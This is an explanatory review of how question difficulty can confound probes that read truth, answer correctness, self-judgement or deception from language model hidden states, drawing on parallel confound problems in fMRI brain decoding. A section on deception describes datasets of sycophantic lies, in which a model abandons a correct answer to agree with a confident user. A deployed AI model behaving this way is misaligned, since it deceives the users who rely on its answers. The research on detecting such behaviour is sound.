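# Difficulty as a Confound in Probes of Language Models, and What Brain Decoding Teaches About It

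## Decoders, probes and what counts as a confound

In neuroscience, a decoder is a classifier that predicts, from a recording of a person's brain activity, what the person was seeing, doing or deciding. AI researchers use a similar small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about a text, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) survey methods that the two fields could share, and treat "probe" as the AI researcher's word for a decoder. Probes attract interest in large part because language models write false answers as fluently as true ones. If a model's internal numbers differed when an answer was wrong, a probe could catch errors that a reader would miss.

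Decoders and probes will both use any difference between the categories they have to tell apart, including differences the researcher never meant to study. An unintended difference of this kind is called a confound. Wrong answers come mostly from hard questions, so a probe can predict wrong answers rather well by detecting only how hard the question is. Brain researchers had the same problem with slow and effortful trials, and they have developed several controls for it.

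### From voxels to a decoder

Much brain decoding relies on functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. When a patch of brain tissue becomes active, oxygen-rich blood flows to it, and the scanner detects the small change this makes in the local magnetic field. It records a separate signal for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a 2004 explainer for lay readers, likens the smallest voxel of the time to a grain of rice and counts about 150,000 of them in a typical brain. The signal tracks neural activity only indirectly, and the mini-review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains that it lags that activity by a few seconds.

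Older analyses tested whether the signal in a single voxel or region rose during a task. Multivariate pattern analysis tests whether the pattern across many voxels differs between conditions. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, illustrate it with an experiment in which people look at striped patches tilted one way or the other. Each trial yields one number per voxel, so with N voxels a trial is a point in N-dimensional space. A linear classifier is then trained to separate the two tilts with a flat boundary in that space.

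With many voxels and few trials, some boundary will nearly always fit the trials at hand, even if only by chance. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they fit the classifier on one part of the data, test it on the rest, repeat until each part has served as the test, and average the results. Good performance on held-out trials shows that the pattern was not an accident of the training trials, but it does not rule out a confound. If one condition contains more of the hard trials in the training data, it very probably does in the test data too, so a decoder that has learned to recognise hard trials will still perform well.

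Even in well-understood cases it can be unclear what a decoder has found. The tilt of a striped patch is easy to decode from the primary visual cortex, where neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns. But those columns are finer than a typical voxel, and Ritchie and colleagues list three competing explanations of why the decoding works, including uneven sampling of the columns and signals from the edges of the stimulus. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because if anything in the data separates the conditions, the classifiers have a good chance of finding it, whether or not the brain uses it.

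### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. To build a probe, a researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token for each text, and trains a classifier to predict the label from it. The model's weights stay fixed. Researchers often choose the last token, because only its hidden state can draw on the whole text.

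The usual probe is a logistic one:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the label is, say, "true". Training finds the w and b that make these probabilities fit the labels. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this form to test whether a model encodes the correctness of each option in a multiple-choice question. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average hidden state and then leave b out, so the probe is a single direction in the space of hidden states, which is where the phrase "truth direction" comes from.

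A probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false" and on how many cases of each kind the test set contains. Most of the work discussed here therefore uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes it for correct and incorrect answers as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half, and an AUROC of 0.5 is chance while 1 is perfect. The constant b shifts every score without changing their order, so it has no effect on AUROC.

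The choice of pairs to compare matters a good deal. A pooled AUROC compares right answers with wrong answers across all questions. A within-question AUROC compares only right and wrong answers to the same question, so the researcher must have the model answer each question several times.

### When an extra variable does harm

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target (the variable the decoder is meant to read), and is encoded in the imaging data. Their example is a decoder that uses grey matter to distinguish people with schizophrenia from people without it. Men have schizophrenia more often than women, and substance abuse is more common among patients. Sex and substance abuse also affect grey matter. A successful decoder may therefore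 be detecting the effects of schizophrenia, sex or substance abuse, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which.

All three conditions have to hold. A decoder cannot use a variable that leaves no trace in the data, and a variable that does not correlate with the target does not help predict it. Whether a variable is of interest depends on the study, as Snoek and colleagues point out. Someone decoding substance abuse from the same scans would have to treat schizophrenia as the confound. Snoek and colleagues divide the information about the target into true signal, which is unrelated to the confound, and confounded signal, which the target and the confound share.

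Whether confounded signal is a problem depends on what the decoder is for. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, recall a 2006 competition in which teams used fMRI data to predict how people had experienced segments of a film. The winners were data scientists who admitted to knowing little about the brain. Many of the voxels their classifier relied on lay in the fluid-filled ventricles and other regions typically associated with physiological noise. The classifier may have been picking up head movements and changes in bodily noise that went along with the film. This information was useful for winning the competition but close to useless as a finding about how the brain represents a film, and the next year's competition added a separate prize for contributions to neuroscience. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*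 gives a more ordinary example. How much people move in the scanner varies with age, so a brain scan that seems to measure the ageing of the brain could be measuring head motion instead.

For prediction, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, use a different definition. They count a variable as a confound if it affects the images and its association with the target in the sample differs from that in the population where the model will be used. On this view, a correlation between the variable and the target does harm only when it is present in the training sample but does not hold in that population.

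Both definitions carry over to language models. A company that wants to send doubtful answers to a human checker loses little if its probe merely flags hard questions, provided that its users' questions vary in difficulty much as the training questions did. But such a probe is no evidence for a scientist's claim that the model internally registers its own mistakes. Most papers on truth probes make claims like the scientist's, so the definition of Snoek and colleagues is more useful for judging them.

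### Four things called truthfulness

The literature on "truth" in language models covers at least four targets, and difficulty is a more serious potential confound for some than for others. An arithmetic example from *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) can be extended to cover all of them.

Some probes test for statement truth, which is whether a text that somebody else wrote and the model reads, such as "14 × 14 = 196", is true. Poulis and colleagues study this and distinguish it from the correctness of a model's outputs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) divides statement truth further into sentences that are true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or, stretching the word somewhat, in the sense of describing ethical behaviour.

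Answer correctness is whether the model's answer to a question is right. If the model writes 197 when asked for 14 × 14, the label is "incorrect". The label depends on both the question and what this particular model wrote on that attempt, since a second attempt might have produced the correct answer, 196.

Lu next asks the model whether its answer is correct. In Lu's example the model puts a probability of 0.86 on "Yes", so it endorses the wrong answer, 197. This self-judgement usually agrees with answer correctness, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers may have learned to detect self-judgement instead. To separate the two, Lu sorts responses into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the model endorses it.

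Deception requires more than a wrong answer. A model that writes 197 because it miscalculated isn't deceiving anyone. Suppose instead that it answers 196 when asked plainly, but switches to 197 after a user who mentions having a doctorate in mathematics says the answer is 197. Ying and colleagues build a dataset of such cases, which they call sycophantic lies. To separate honesty from accuracy, they count changes of answer rather than all agreement with the user. In another of their datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

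### Difficulty for whom

"Difficulty" is also a loose word. Here it means how likely an item is to be answered wrongly, which depends on who is answering. Difficulty for people is the share of people who get the item wrong, and difficulty for a given model is the share of that model's attempts that fail. The two can differ. For example, Kirin's model has only 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but it gets about 95% of a set of grade-school word problems right, and plenty of schoolchildren would do worse.

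Difficulty for a model also depends on the test conditions. On the same word problems, Kirin found that 60.6% of answers counted as correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. With a 448-token limit, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the tighter limit were unfinished.

Few studies measure difficulty directly. More often, they use a feature of the task that should correlate with it. Poulis and colleagues count the operations needed to check a statement, and Kirin counts the rule applications in the proof of a logic puzzle. These counts are convenient because they are available before anyone attempts the task, but they are imperfect proxies for difficulty, since a long proof can be easy.

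Effort is the work a person puts into an item. It differs from difficulty, because a person can give up at once on a hard question or labour over an easy one. Reaction time, the interval between the appearance of the item and the response, tends to grow with both difficulty and effort, but tiredness and caution also lengthen it. It is often the best measure of difficulty that brain imaging studies have. Language models have no exact counterpart to reaction time, since a standard model passes each token through its layers once, however hard the question is. The closest measure is the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and long solutions are wrong more often, as Kirin notes.

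### A thousand questions

Whether difficulty correlates with the target depends largely on where the labels come from. When the target is statement truth, the researcher can prevent the correlation by turning each question, easy or hard, into one true sentence and one false one, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Hard questions then supply as many true sentences as false ones, as do easy questions, so a probe that could detect only the difficulty of the underlying question would score 0.5.

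Difficulty can still be a confound when a dataset has as many true sentences as false ones. If the true sentences came from an obscure almanac and the false ones were obvious errors, a probe could predict the label from difficulty. The same applies to sums, since an absurdly wrong total is easier to reject than a near miss. Poulis and colleagues guard against this by keeping every false result within ten of the correct one.

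When the target is answer correctness, the labels come from the model's own successes and failures rather than from the researcher. Hard questions are by definition the ones the model fails more often, so a correlation between correctness and difficulty is almost unavoidable unless all the questions are equally difficult for the model. Kirin compares this to a teacher who expects a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard and is often right without looking at the student.

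Some arithmetic shows how far such a teacher can get. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions once each. Half of them are easy, and the model has a 90% chance of getting any one of these right. The other half are hard, and its chance there is 30%. On average this gives:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy questions | 450 | 50 |
| 500 hard questions | 150 | 350 |

Suppose the only thing a probe can read from the hidden state is whether the question is easy or hard. It predicts "right" for every easy question and "wrong" for every hard one. It is correct 450 + 350 = 800 times, an accuracy of 80%, compared with 60% for always guessing "right".

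The probe's pooled AUROC is also good. There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 157,500 pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 7,500 pairs the reverse is true, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 75,000, both questions are easy or both are hard, and the scores tie. Counting each tie as half gives (157,500 + 37,500) / 240,000, or about 0.81.

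If the model then answers every question a second time, about 300 of the questions will have one right answer and one wrong answer, 90 of them easy and 210 hard. The probe gives both answers to a question the same score because the question has not changed, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. A test on hard questions alone would also expose the probe, since every answer would get the same score. Restricting the test to hard questions is the kind of shift between sample and population that Rao and colleagues warn about.

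This explanation could apply to real probes. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass the task's tests. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and reaches an average AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657. This is a question-only baseline, meaning that it uses information about the question but none about the attempt. The probe does far better, but prompt length is a crude measure of difficulty, and the hidden state may well contain a finer one. The hidden state may also contain the beginnings of a plan for the code, and we can't tell from a score taken before the attempt starts which of these the probe uses.

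For self-judgement and deception, the correlation with difficulty is less automatic but still likely. A model probably rejects more of its answers to questions it finds hard, and it probably gives way to a confident user more readily when it was already unsure. Ying and colleagues address the second possibility by pairing each sycophantic answer with a case where the model kept its original answer, using the same question and user biography for both.

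### Difficulty as moderator and as cause

Difficulty can do more than stand in for the target. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, sorts such "third variables" by their relationships to the cause and the outcome under study. Its moderator and mediator categories also matter for probes.

A moderator changes the strength of a relationship. Difficulty is a moderator when a probe detects truth well on easy items but poorly on hard ones. The experiments of Poulis and colleagues show this clearly because each task has equal numbers of true and false statements, all of which need the same kind of checking. When a statement says how many of two listed cities are in a given country, a probe trained on that task has an AUROC of about 1.0. With five cities the AUROC falls to about 0.75, and most of the drop occurs between two cities and three. Difficulty lowers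 the probe's score here rather than inflating it, so a researcher who tested only the easy task would overestimate how widely the probe works. Controls designed for confounds do not address this problem, and the remedy is to report results separately for each level of difficulty.

Difficulty can also lie on the causal path to the target, as what statisticians call a mediator. Suppose a puzzle needs four steps and the model loses track at the third. The length of the proof helped cause the error by making the model lose track, and that internal state is what a researcher would hope to find with a probe. Another probe might register only that the puzzle is long. Both probes would predict errors, and both predictions would correlate with difficulty, so correlations alone cannot separate the two cases. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* points out that confounders and mediators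 are both associated with the cause and with the outcome, and that the distinction between them is conceptual.

So not everything related to difficulty should be removed. A control that removes all of it will discard the trivial information that the puzzle is long, but also some of the evidence that the model has gone wrong. Difficulty may still count as a confound under Snoek and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the researcher wants to know and doesn't mention causes. A researcher probing for answer correctness has to choose between two claims. If the claim is that the hidden state shows that the model tends to get this sort of question wrong, then difficulty for this model is exactly what the probe should measure. If the claim is that the hidden state shows that this particular attempt is going wrong, that difficulty is a confound.

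## Reaction time and the decoding of task rules in brain imaging

In a brain-imaging experiment, a person might press the left button for a circle and the right button for a square, then swap the buttons when a cue changes. Psychologists call each mapping from stimulus to response a rule. By the early 2010s, several research groups had reported decoding the rule a person was using from activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. This suggested that the region represents rules.

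Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, cast doubt on that conclusion with a new fMRI dataset on task rules. A conventional analysis, which tests whether the signal is stronger under one rule than the other across the group, found no difference. Standard decoding of the same data appeared to find rule information in several prefrontal regions. Researchers often took this combination to mean that decoding, which uses the whole pattern of voxels, was more sensitive.

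Todd and colleagues found that differences in reaction time between the rules could explain the decoding results, which disappeared once they controlled for those differences. Some people were slower with one rule and some with the other, so reaction time did not differ between the rules across the group.

Discover Magazine's *fMRI*, an article about the paper, illustrates the problem with fruit. Suppose people in a scanner imagine apples on some trials and bananas on others, and each person may find it easier to imagine whichever fruit they had for breakfast. A brain area that becomes more active when a person concentrates hard would then respond differently to apples and bananas in nearly everyone. A researcher might conclude that the area encodes fruit, and comparing average difficulty would not reveal the mistake, since the two tasks are equally hard for the group as a whole.

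### Why slow trials look different in the scanner

A decoder can exploit reaction time only if slow trials leave a mark on the scan. They do, because blood flow responds so sluggishly. Suppose the neurons in some region fire at a steady intensity a for T seconds while a person works on a trial. The blood response to each instant of firing rises and fades over many seconds, so the responses to successive instants overlap, and they add up approximately. When T is short compared with the blood response, the peak of the signal is roughly

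peak ≈ c · a · T

where c is a constant for that region. A trial that keeps the neurons busy for 1.2 seconds therefore produces about twice the peak of a trial that keeps them busy for 0.6 seconds, although they fire no harder. Doubling the intensity would have had the same effect. Yarkoni (2010), in *time-on-task effects in fMRI research*, argues that researchers cannot easily escape this consequence. Most fMRI studies use designs whose analysis already assumes that responses add up, and if the assumption were badly wrong, a large part of the literature would be in doubt.

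In *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter*, Yarkoni, Barch and colleagues (2009) tested how general the effect is by reanalysing five datasets from 252 young adults. The participants had held words and faces in memory, chosen cards for points or rated emotional pictures. Average reaction times ranged from 0.64 seconds in the card task to 1.27 seconds in the rating task.

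The signal should rise with reaction time if people are slow on a trial because some mental process runs for longer, but fall if they are slow because they are putting in less effort or are poorly prepared. Either was possible, so Yarkoni and colleagues estimated the signal separately at seven points after each stimulus, without assuming its shape. They counted a region only if its signal was related to reaction time in all five datasets, and 33 regions qualified. Across much of the brain, the response started later on slow trials. In frontal regions at the side of the brain and along the midline, it also grew in proportion to reaction time.

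These frontal regions are in the same broad part of the brain where decoders had seemed to find task rules. A person who is a little slower with one rule will tend to have a stronger signal there under that rule, whatever the rule is. Yarkoni and colleagues report that only 9% of 170 studies had allowed for this by including reaction time in their models.

Reaction time is also a problem for conventional analyses when one condition is slower for nearly everybody. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they take longer when "red" appears in blue ink than when it appears in red. The mismatched trials also produce extra frontal activity, which may reflect the longer reaction time rather than a brain mechanism that deals with conflict. Poldrack's *Improving the validity of brain-behavior associations* cites a 2011 study by Grinband and colleagues in which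 the extra activity disappeared after they removed the effect of reaction time. That study had only 23 participants, but *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* reports a similar result for another interference task, using trials matched on reaction time.

Psychologists choose tasks like the Stroop because reaction times differ between conditions, which is their main evidence that the conditions engage the mind differently. But this difference also makes the brain scans hard to interpret. Mumford and colleagues, whose work Poldrack's talk mainly draws on, call this problem the response time paradox.

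Some researchers account for reaction time by setting each trial's modelled length equal to it, while others add it to the model as a separate predictor, according to the 2014 review *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies*. Mumford and colleagues recommend giving all trials the same modelled length and adding reaction time alongside the conditions. Their model estimates how much of the signal is associated with time on task and how much with the condition itself.

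### How opposite differences add up

Time on task explains why one person's scans might differ between two rules, but not how a difference that averages out to zero across a group could produce a positive group result. Todd and colleagues traced this to the way researchers combine results from different people. A conventional analysis combines each person's signed signal difference, while decoding studies commonly combine each person's decoding accuracy, which doesn't show the direction of the difference.

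A made-up example with 20 people and one prefrontal voxel illustrates the effect. The voxel's signal does not reflect the content of either rule. Within each person, it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. Ten people are slower with rule A, so their average signal is higher by 1 under rule A. The other ten are slower with rule B, so their average signal is higher by 1 under rule B.

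The conventional analysis subtracts the signal under rule B from the signal under rule A, which gives +1 for ten people and −1 for the other ten. The average is zero, so the analysis correctly finds no effect of the rule.

A decoder trained on one person's trials places its cut-off halfway between that person's two averages, half a standard deviation from each. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the decoder's accuracy is

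accuracy = Φ(|d| / 2)

where d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. With d = +1, the accuracy is Φ(0.5), or about 69%. With d = −1 it is also 69%, because the decoder simply learns that a strong signal means rule B instead of rule A. The vertical bars around d, which mark its absolute value, are where the sign drops out.

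| | Ten people slower with rule A | Ten people slower with rule B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal under A minus signal under B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a decoder trained separately for each person | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Accuracy of a single decoder for everyone, "strong signal means rule A" | 69% | 31% | 50% |

The group average of 69% would look convincing. With 100 test trials for each of the 20 people, chance alone would move the average only about one percentage point from 50%.

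The effect can also occur when people don't fall into two distinct groups, as they do in the example. Suppose people's differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Most people then have only a slight difference, in one direction or the other, and the conventional analysis again shows no average difference. Well-trained decoders would still average about 58%, because expected accuracy is 50% for people with no difference and higher for everyone else, whichever direction their difference takes.

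This undermines a standard precaution in experimental design. Researchers often let a nuisance affect every participant but arrange for it to affect different participants in opposite ways. For instance, half of the participants might practise rule A first and the other half rule B, so that any advantage from early practice cancels out when the researcher averages signed differences. If the researcher averages accuracies instead, the practice effect adds to the result for both halves of the group.

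The last row of the table suggests using one decoder for everyone as a remedy. A decoder that had learned only to recognise slow trials would do well on half of the people and badly on the rest. Brain researchers seldom have this option, because people's brains differ in their fine spatial organisation. Nakuci (2024) notes that decoding across individuals is generally much poorer than decoding within one individual. A shared decoder might therefore fail even if every participant's prefrontal cortex represented the rule, but in slightly different arrangements of voxels. In the lecture slides *MVPA caveats*, Lustig rates methods that keep the direction of individual effects as "probably OK", and also recommends better experimental designs, regression on reaction time and more careful interpretation.

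Todd and colleagues used regression, separately for each person, to remove the part of the signal that reaction time predicted. In the example above, reaction time would predict the shift in each person's signal between the rules, whether the signal rose or fell. Removing that shift would leave the decoder with nothing to learn, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

### Representing a rule and predicting one

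Todd and colleagues, in a passage that Discover Magazine quotes, limit their criticism to claims of the form "Brain region A represents information X". They don't object to the claim that a brain region "can predict behavior" of some kind. In the 20-person example, a decoder can predict which rule a person is using, and would continue to do so in new trials from the same person, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the voxel carries the content of the rule.

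Even the predictive claim holds only while the confound does not change. If a participant practised the harder rule until they applied both rules equally fast, a decoder that relied on time on task would stop working. A decoder that had picked up the rule itself should keep working, provided that the brain still encoded the rule in the same way. An experimenter could therefore, in principle, tell which kind of decoder they have by changing the difficulty of the rules.

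Reaction time is only one of many things that can differ between two tasks for a particular person. According to Discover Magazine, some participants may find one set of stimuli more boring, pleasant or annoying than the other, and these reactions could let a decoder tell the tasks apart in the same way. Regressing out reaction time would remove these effects only to the extent that they make people faster or slower.

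### A dataset in which reaction time hardly mattered

If reaction time explained one set of rule-decoding results, it might explain many of the earlier ones. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, examined this possibility in their own data, in which a decoder also distinguished task rules. They compared two ways of removing the effect of reaction time. Neither changed the decoding much, so the decoder was not using reaction time in this dataset.

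Woolgar and colleagues agree that confounds that run in opposite directions in different participants tend to average out in a conventional group analysis, and that anything that distinguishes the conditions within individual participants can drive a decoding result. In their view, decoding is more sensitive but less specific, meaning that it detects more differences but reveals less about what they are. They conclude that researchers have to think harder about what differs between their conditions, but that this extra work is no reason to go back to a less sensitive method.

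Together, the two papers show that the size of the problem has to be measured in each dataset. Todd and colleagues proved that reaction time can produce a false finding of rule representation, and this probably happened in their own data. They left open whether earlier findings were false. Woolgar and colleagues found that reaction time did not create this problem in their data, but their result does not rule it out in other datasets.

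A decoding result that survives the removal of reaction time is also easier to interpret than one that disappears. If accuracy stays high, a simple effect of reaction time was not responsible for it. If accuracy falls to chance, the decoder may have relied on time on task alone, as in the 20-person example. But if a participant has a weak grasp of rule B, the prefrontal cortex might encode the rule less clearly and the participant might hesitate before each response. Removing reaction time would then remove some of the real signal, so a null result would be weak evidence about whether the region represents rules. The correction removes little real signal if people are slower with one rule only because they happened to practice it less.

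### Checks in later studies

Later decoding studies have often checked for reaction time, in different ways. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* (2020) compares how far brain patterns in two large networks differ between tasks, steps and items as people carry out tasks with several steps. Because people were faster on some tasks and items than on others, the analysis added the difference in reaction time as a further predictor of the difference between brain patterns. Reaction time explained no additional variation in either network, and the main findings held. The results for the current step remained very strong, with t-statistics of 7.3 and 8.0 in the two networks. But information about the task appeared in only one network, with a t-statistic of 2.1, so modest leftover confounding would matter much more for that result.

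Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*. They scanned 35 students who judged whether adjectives such as "honest" or "greedy" described themselves or, in other blocks of trials, a close friend. A decoder distinguished the two kinds of block with 63.14% accuracy. People might well answer faster about themselves than about a friend, so they also tried to decode whether a block had short or long reaction times. Accuracy was 51.71%, about chance level.

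Their check tests whether reaction time leaves a trace in the data, as any confound must. If a decoder trained to detect reaction time fails, the decoder that distinguishes self from friend is unlikely to be relying on it. Both decoders ignore the sign of an effect, so the check could detect effects of reaction time that run in opposite directions in different people. But the check relies on a null result, and it would miss an effect of reaction time if the long and short blocks differed less in speed than the self and friend blocks did.

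In their main analysis, Levorsen and colleagues moved a small sphere through the brain and trained a decoder on the voxels inside it at each position. As another precaution, they first subtracted the sphere's average signal, so the decoder could not use a rise in signal that was equal throughout the sphere. This removes the simplest form of the time-on-task effect, but slow trials may raise the signal more in some voxels than in others, and subtracting the average does not remove that pattern.

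In *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*, Yoshida, Saito and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography rather than fMRI, recording electrical activity from the scalps of 36 people. This method follows brain activity from moment to moment, so it avoids the slow build-up of blood flow, but it does not avoid the confound altogether. Participants saw offers of points for counting dots and decided whether to accept or avoid each one. Accuracy in decoding their decisions rose above chance about 260 milliseconds after an offer appeared. But people always accepted with one key and declined with another, and they could take as long as they liked, so the decision was tied to a finger movement and possibly to a difference in speed.

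Yoshida and colleagues therefore added four analyses to separate their findings about reward and effort from visual features, reaction time and key presses. In one, they compared each person's brain activity with that person's own ratings of the offers and with other people's ratings. Everyone saw the same colours and dots, so visual features could not make brain activity match a person's own ratings more closely than other people's. Reaction time could, since people presumably hesitate over offers they personally find hard to judge. This comparison thus helps with confounds that everyone shares, but not with the individual differences that Todd and colleagues warned about, so reaction time needs its own control.

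### Opposite signs in probe studies

The arithmetic in the 20-person example does not depend on anything about brains, which suggests that it also applies to language models. A researcher who trains a new probe for each dataset, layer or model and then averages the probes' accuracies is combining results the way decoding studies combine them across people. Using AUROC instead of accuracy does not avoid the problem, because each new probe will learn whichever direction gives a score above 0.5.

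Suppose a researcher has two datasets of true and false statements. In one, the true statements are obscure and the false ones are obvious errors. The other pairs well-known truths with subtle errors. Across both datasets, the true and false statements are equally difficult on average. If difficulty shifts a model's hidden states by as much as reaction time shifted the signal in the earlier example, a separate probe for each dataset could reach 69% accuracy by detecting difficulty alone. The researcher might then report that truth can be decoded in two very different datasets.

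The researcher could expose the problem by training a probe on the first dataset and applying it unchanged to the second, where a probe that detected only difficulty would score 31%. Scores well below chance are therefore informative, and a researcher who reverses a probe's output whenever it scores below 50% again discards the sign.

Within one model, probe researchers have an advantage over brain researchers because each coordinate of the hidden state at a given layer is the same across datasets, so they can apply a fixed direction to any number of datasets. Comparing models is much like comparing two brains, because a direction in one model's hidden states has no automatic counterpart in another's. Researchers can still find the sign of each probe's relationship with difficulty by checking whether its scores for true statements alone rise or fall as difficulty increases. If scores rise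 in some models and fall in others, the average relationship could be zero even though every probe is partly detecting difficulty.

Keeping the sign helps only when the confound changes direction, so it is more useful for statement truth than for answer correctness. A researcher who writes or selects statements can make the true ones harder in one dataset and easier in another. With answer correctness, the confound with difficulty for the model has the same direction in every dataset. The Stroop task is similar, because nearly everyone is slower in the same condition and the conventional analysis does not remove the confound. A fixed direction that detected only how hard a question is for the model could therefore score above chance on many datasets and look like a general signal of correctness.

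## How strongly language models encode difficulty, and how far it predicts correct answers

Difficulty can confound a probe for answer correctness only if the model's hidden states encode difficulty and difficulty predicts which answers are right. There is strong evidence that hidden states encode difficulty, but how well difficulty predicts correctness varies widely across datasets and models.

### Decoding difficulty from hidden states

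Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is. The problems came from Easy2Hard-Bench, which gives each one a difficulty score. The scores reflect secondary-school students' results on questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and human contestants' results on Codeforces programming problems. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they reflect how often other language models succeeded.

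The AMC and GSM8K scores rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that person i answers question j correctly is

p = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

where θᵢ is the person's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is the same function as in a logistic probe. Fitting all the answers at once separates hard questions from weak test-takers, which a plain failure rate would mix up if stronger students had attempted the harder questions.

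Lugoloobi and Russell saved the hidden states after the end of each problem, before the model had written anything. They trained linear probes at every layer on four-fifths of the problems and tested them on the rest. They scored the probes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a probe ranks the problems in exactly the right order of difficulty and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the right one. The best model reached 0.88 on the AMC questions, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. Even a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.84 on the AMC questions. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the best result among many layers and token positions, but that selection could not produce a correlation near 0.88.

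Lugoloobi and Russell concluded from the gap between AMC and GSM8K that models encode difficulty for people better than difficulty for language models. But the two sets contain different problems, and the GSM8K scores measure difficulty for models other than the one being probed. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They had each model attempt the AMC questions several times, so that every question had both a difficulty for students and a success rate for that model. They also trained a predictor on only the words in each question, with more weight on rarer words (TF-IDF).

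| Target | Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | Probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students | Words in the question | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| This model's success rate | Probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| This model's success rate | Words in the question | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The probes again predicted difficulty for students better than difficulty for the models. Part of the gap may come from noise in the labels. GPT-OSS-20B attempted each question only five times, so its success rate could take six values and included chance variation that no probe can predict. But the Qwen model attempted each question 50 times, and its correlation was still only 0.64.

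Difficulty for the model itself can help a correctness probe most, so the lower numbers for that kind of difficulty matter more here, and they are high enough to confound such a probe. In every reasoning setting, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own record predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so the hidden states contain information that tracks difficulty for this model more closely than the human scale does.

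Training can change what a model encodes. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on math problems with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights according to an automatic check of its answers. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They fitted new probes to the model saved after each step. Probes for the AMC scores held steady or improved, while those for the GSM8K scores lost up to half their performance in the early and middle layers. After an adjustment for overall progress in training, the model's test accuracy was higher at steps where the AMC probes did better, and slightly lower at steps where the GSM8K probes did better.

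Lugoloobi and Russell take this to mean that reinforcement learning strengthens a stable representation of human difficulty and overwrites a noisier one. But the GSM8K scores were fixed by how hard the problems had been for other models, so they may have described this model less well as it improved. The main analysis also follows only one training run. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who wants to control for difficulty for the model should measure it again after further training.

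Two other studies found traces of difficulty without training a probe. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), harder questions produced sparser hidden states in the last layer, with fewer of the numbers in each state carrying most of the activity. The pattern held across several reasoning benchmarks and model families.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, trained a small network to estimate benchmark scores efficiently. It used the hidden states of ten models at the end of their answers to predict whether each answer was correct, and compressed each hidden state into 32 numbers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the main axis along which questions differed in this compressed space correlated with their difficulty at about 0.46. The network came to represent difficulty even though its training labels recorded only whether answers were correct.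 A correctness probe can unintentionally become a partial difficulty probe in the same way.

### Difficulty on unfamiliar tasks

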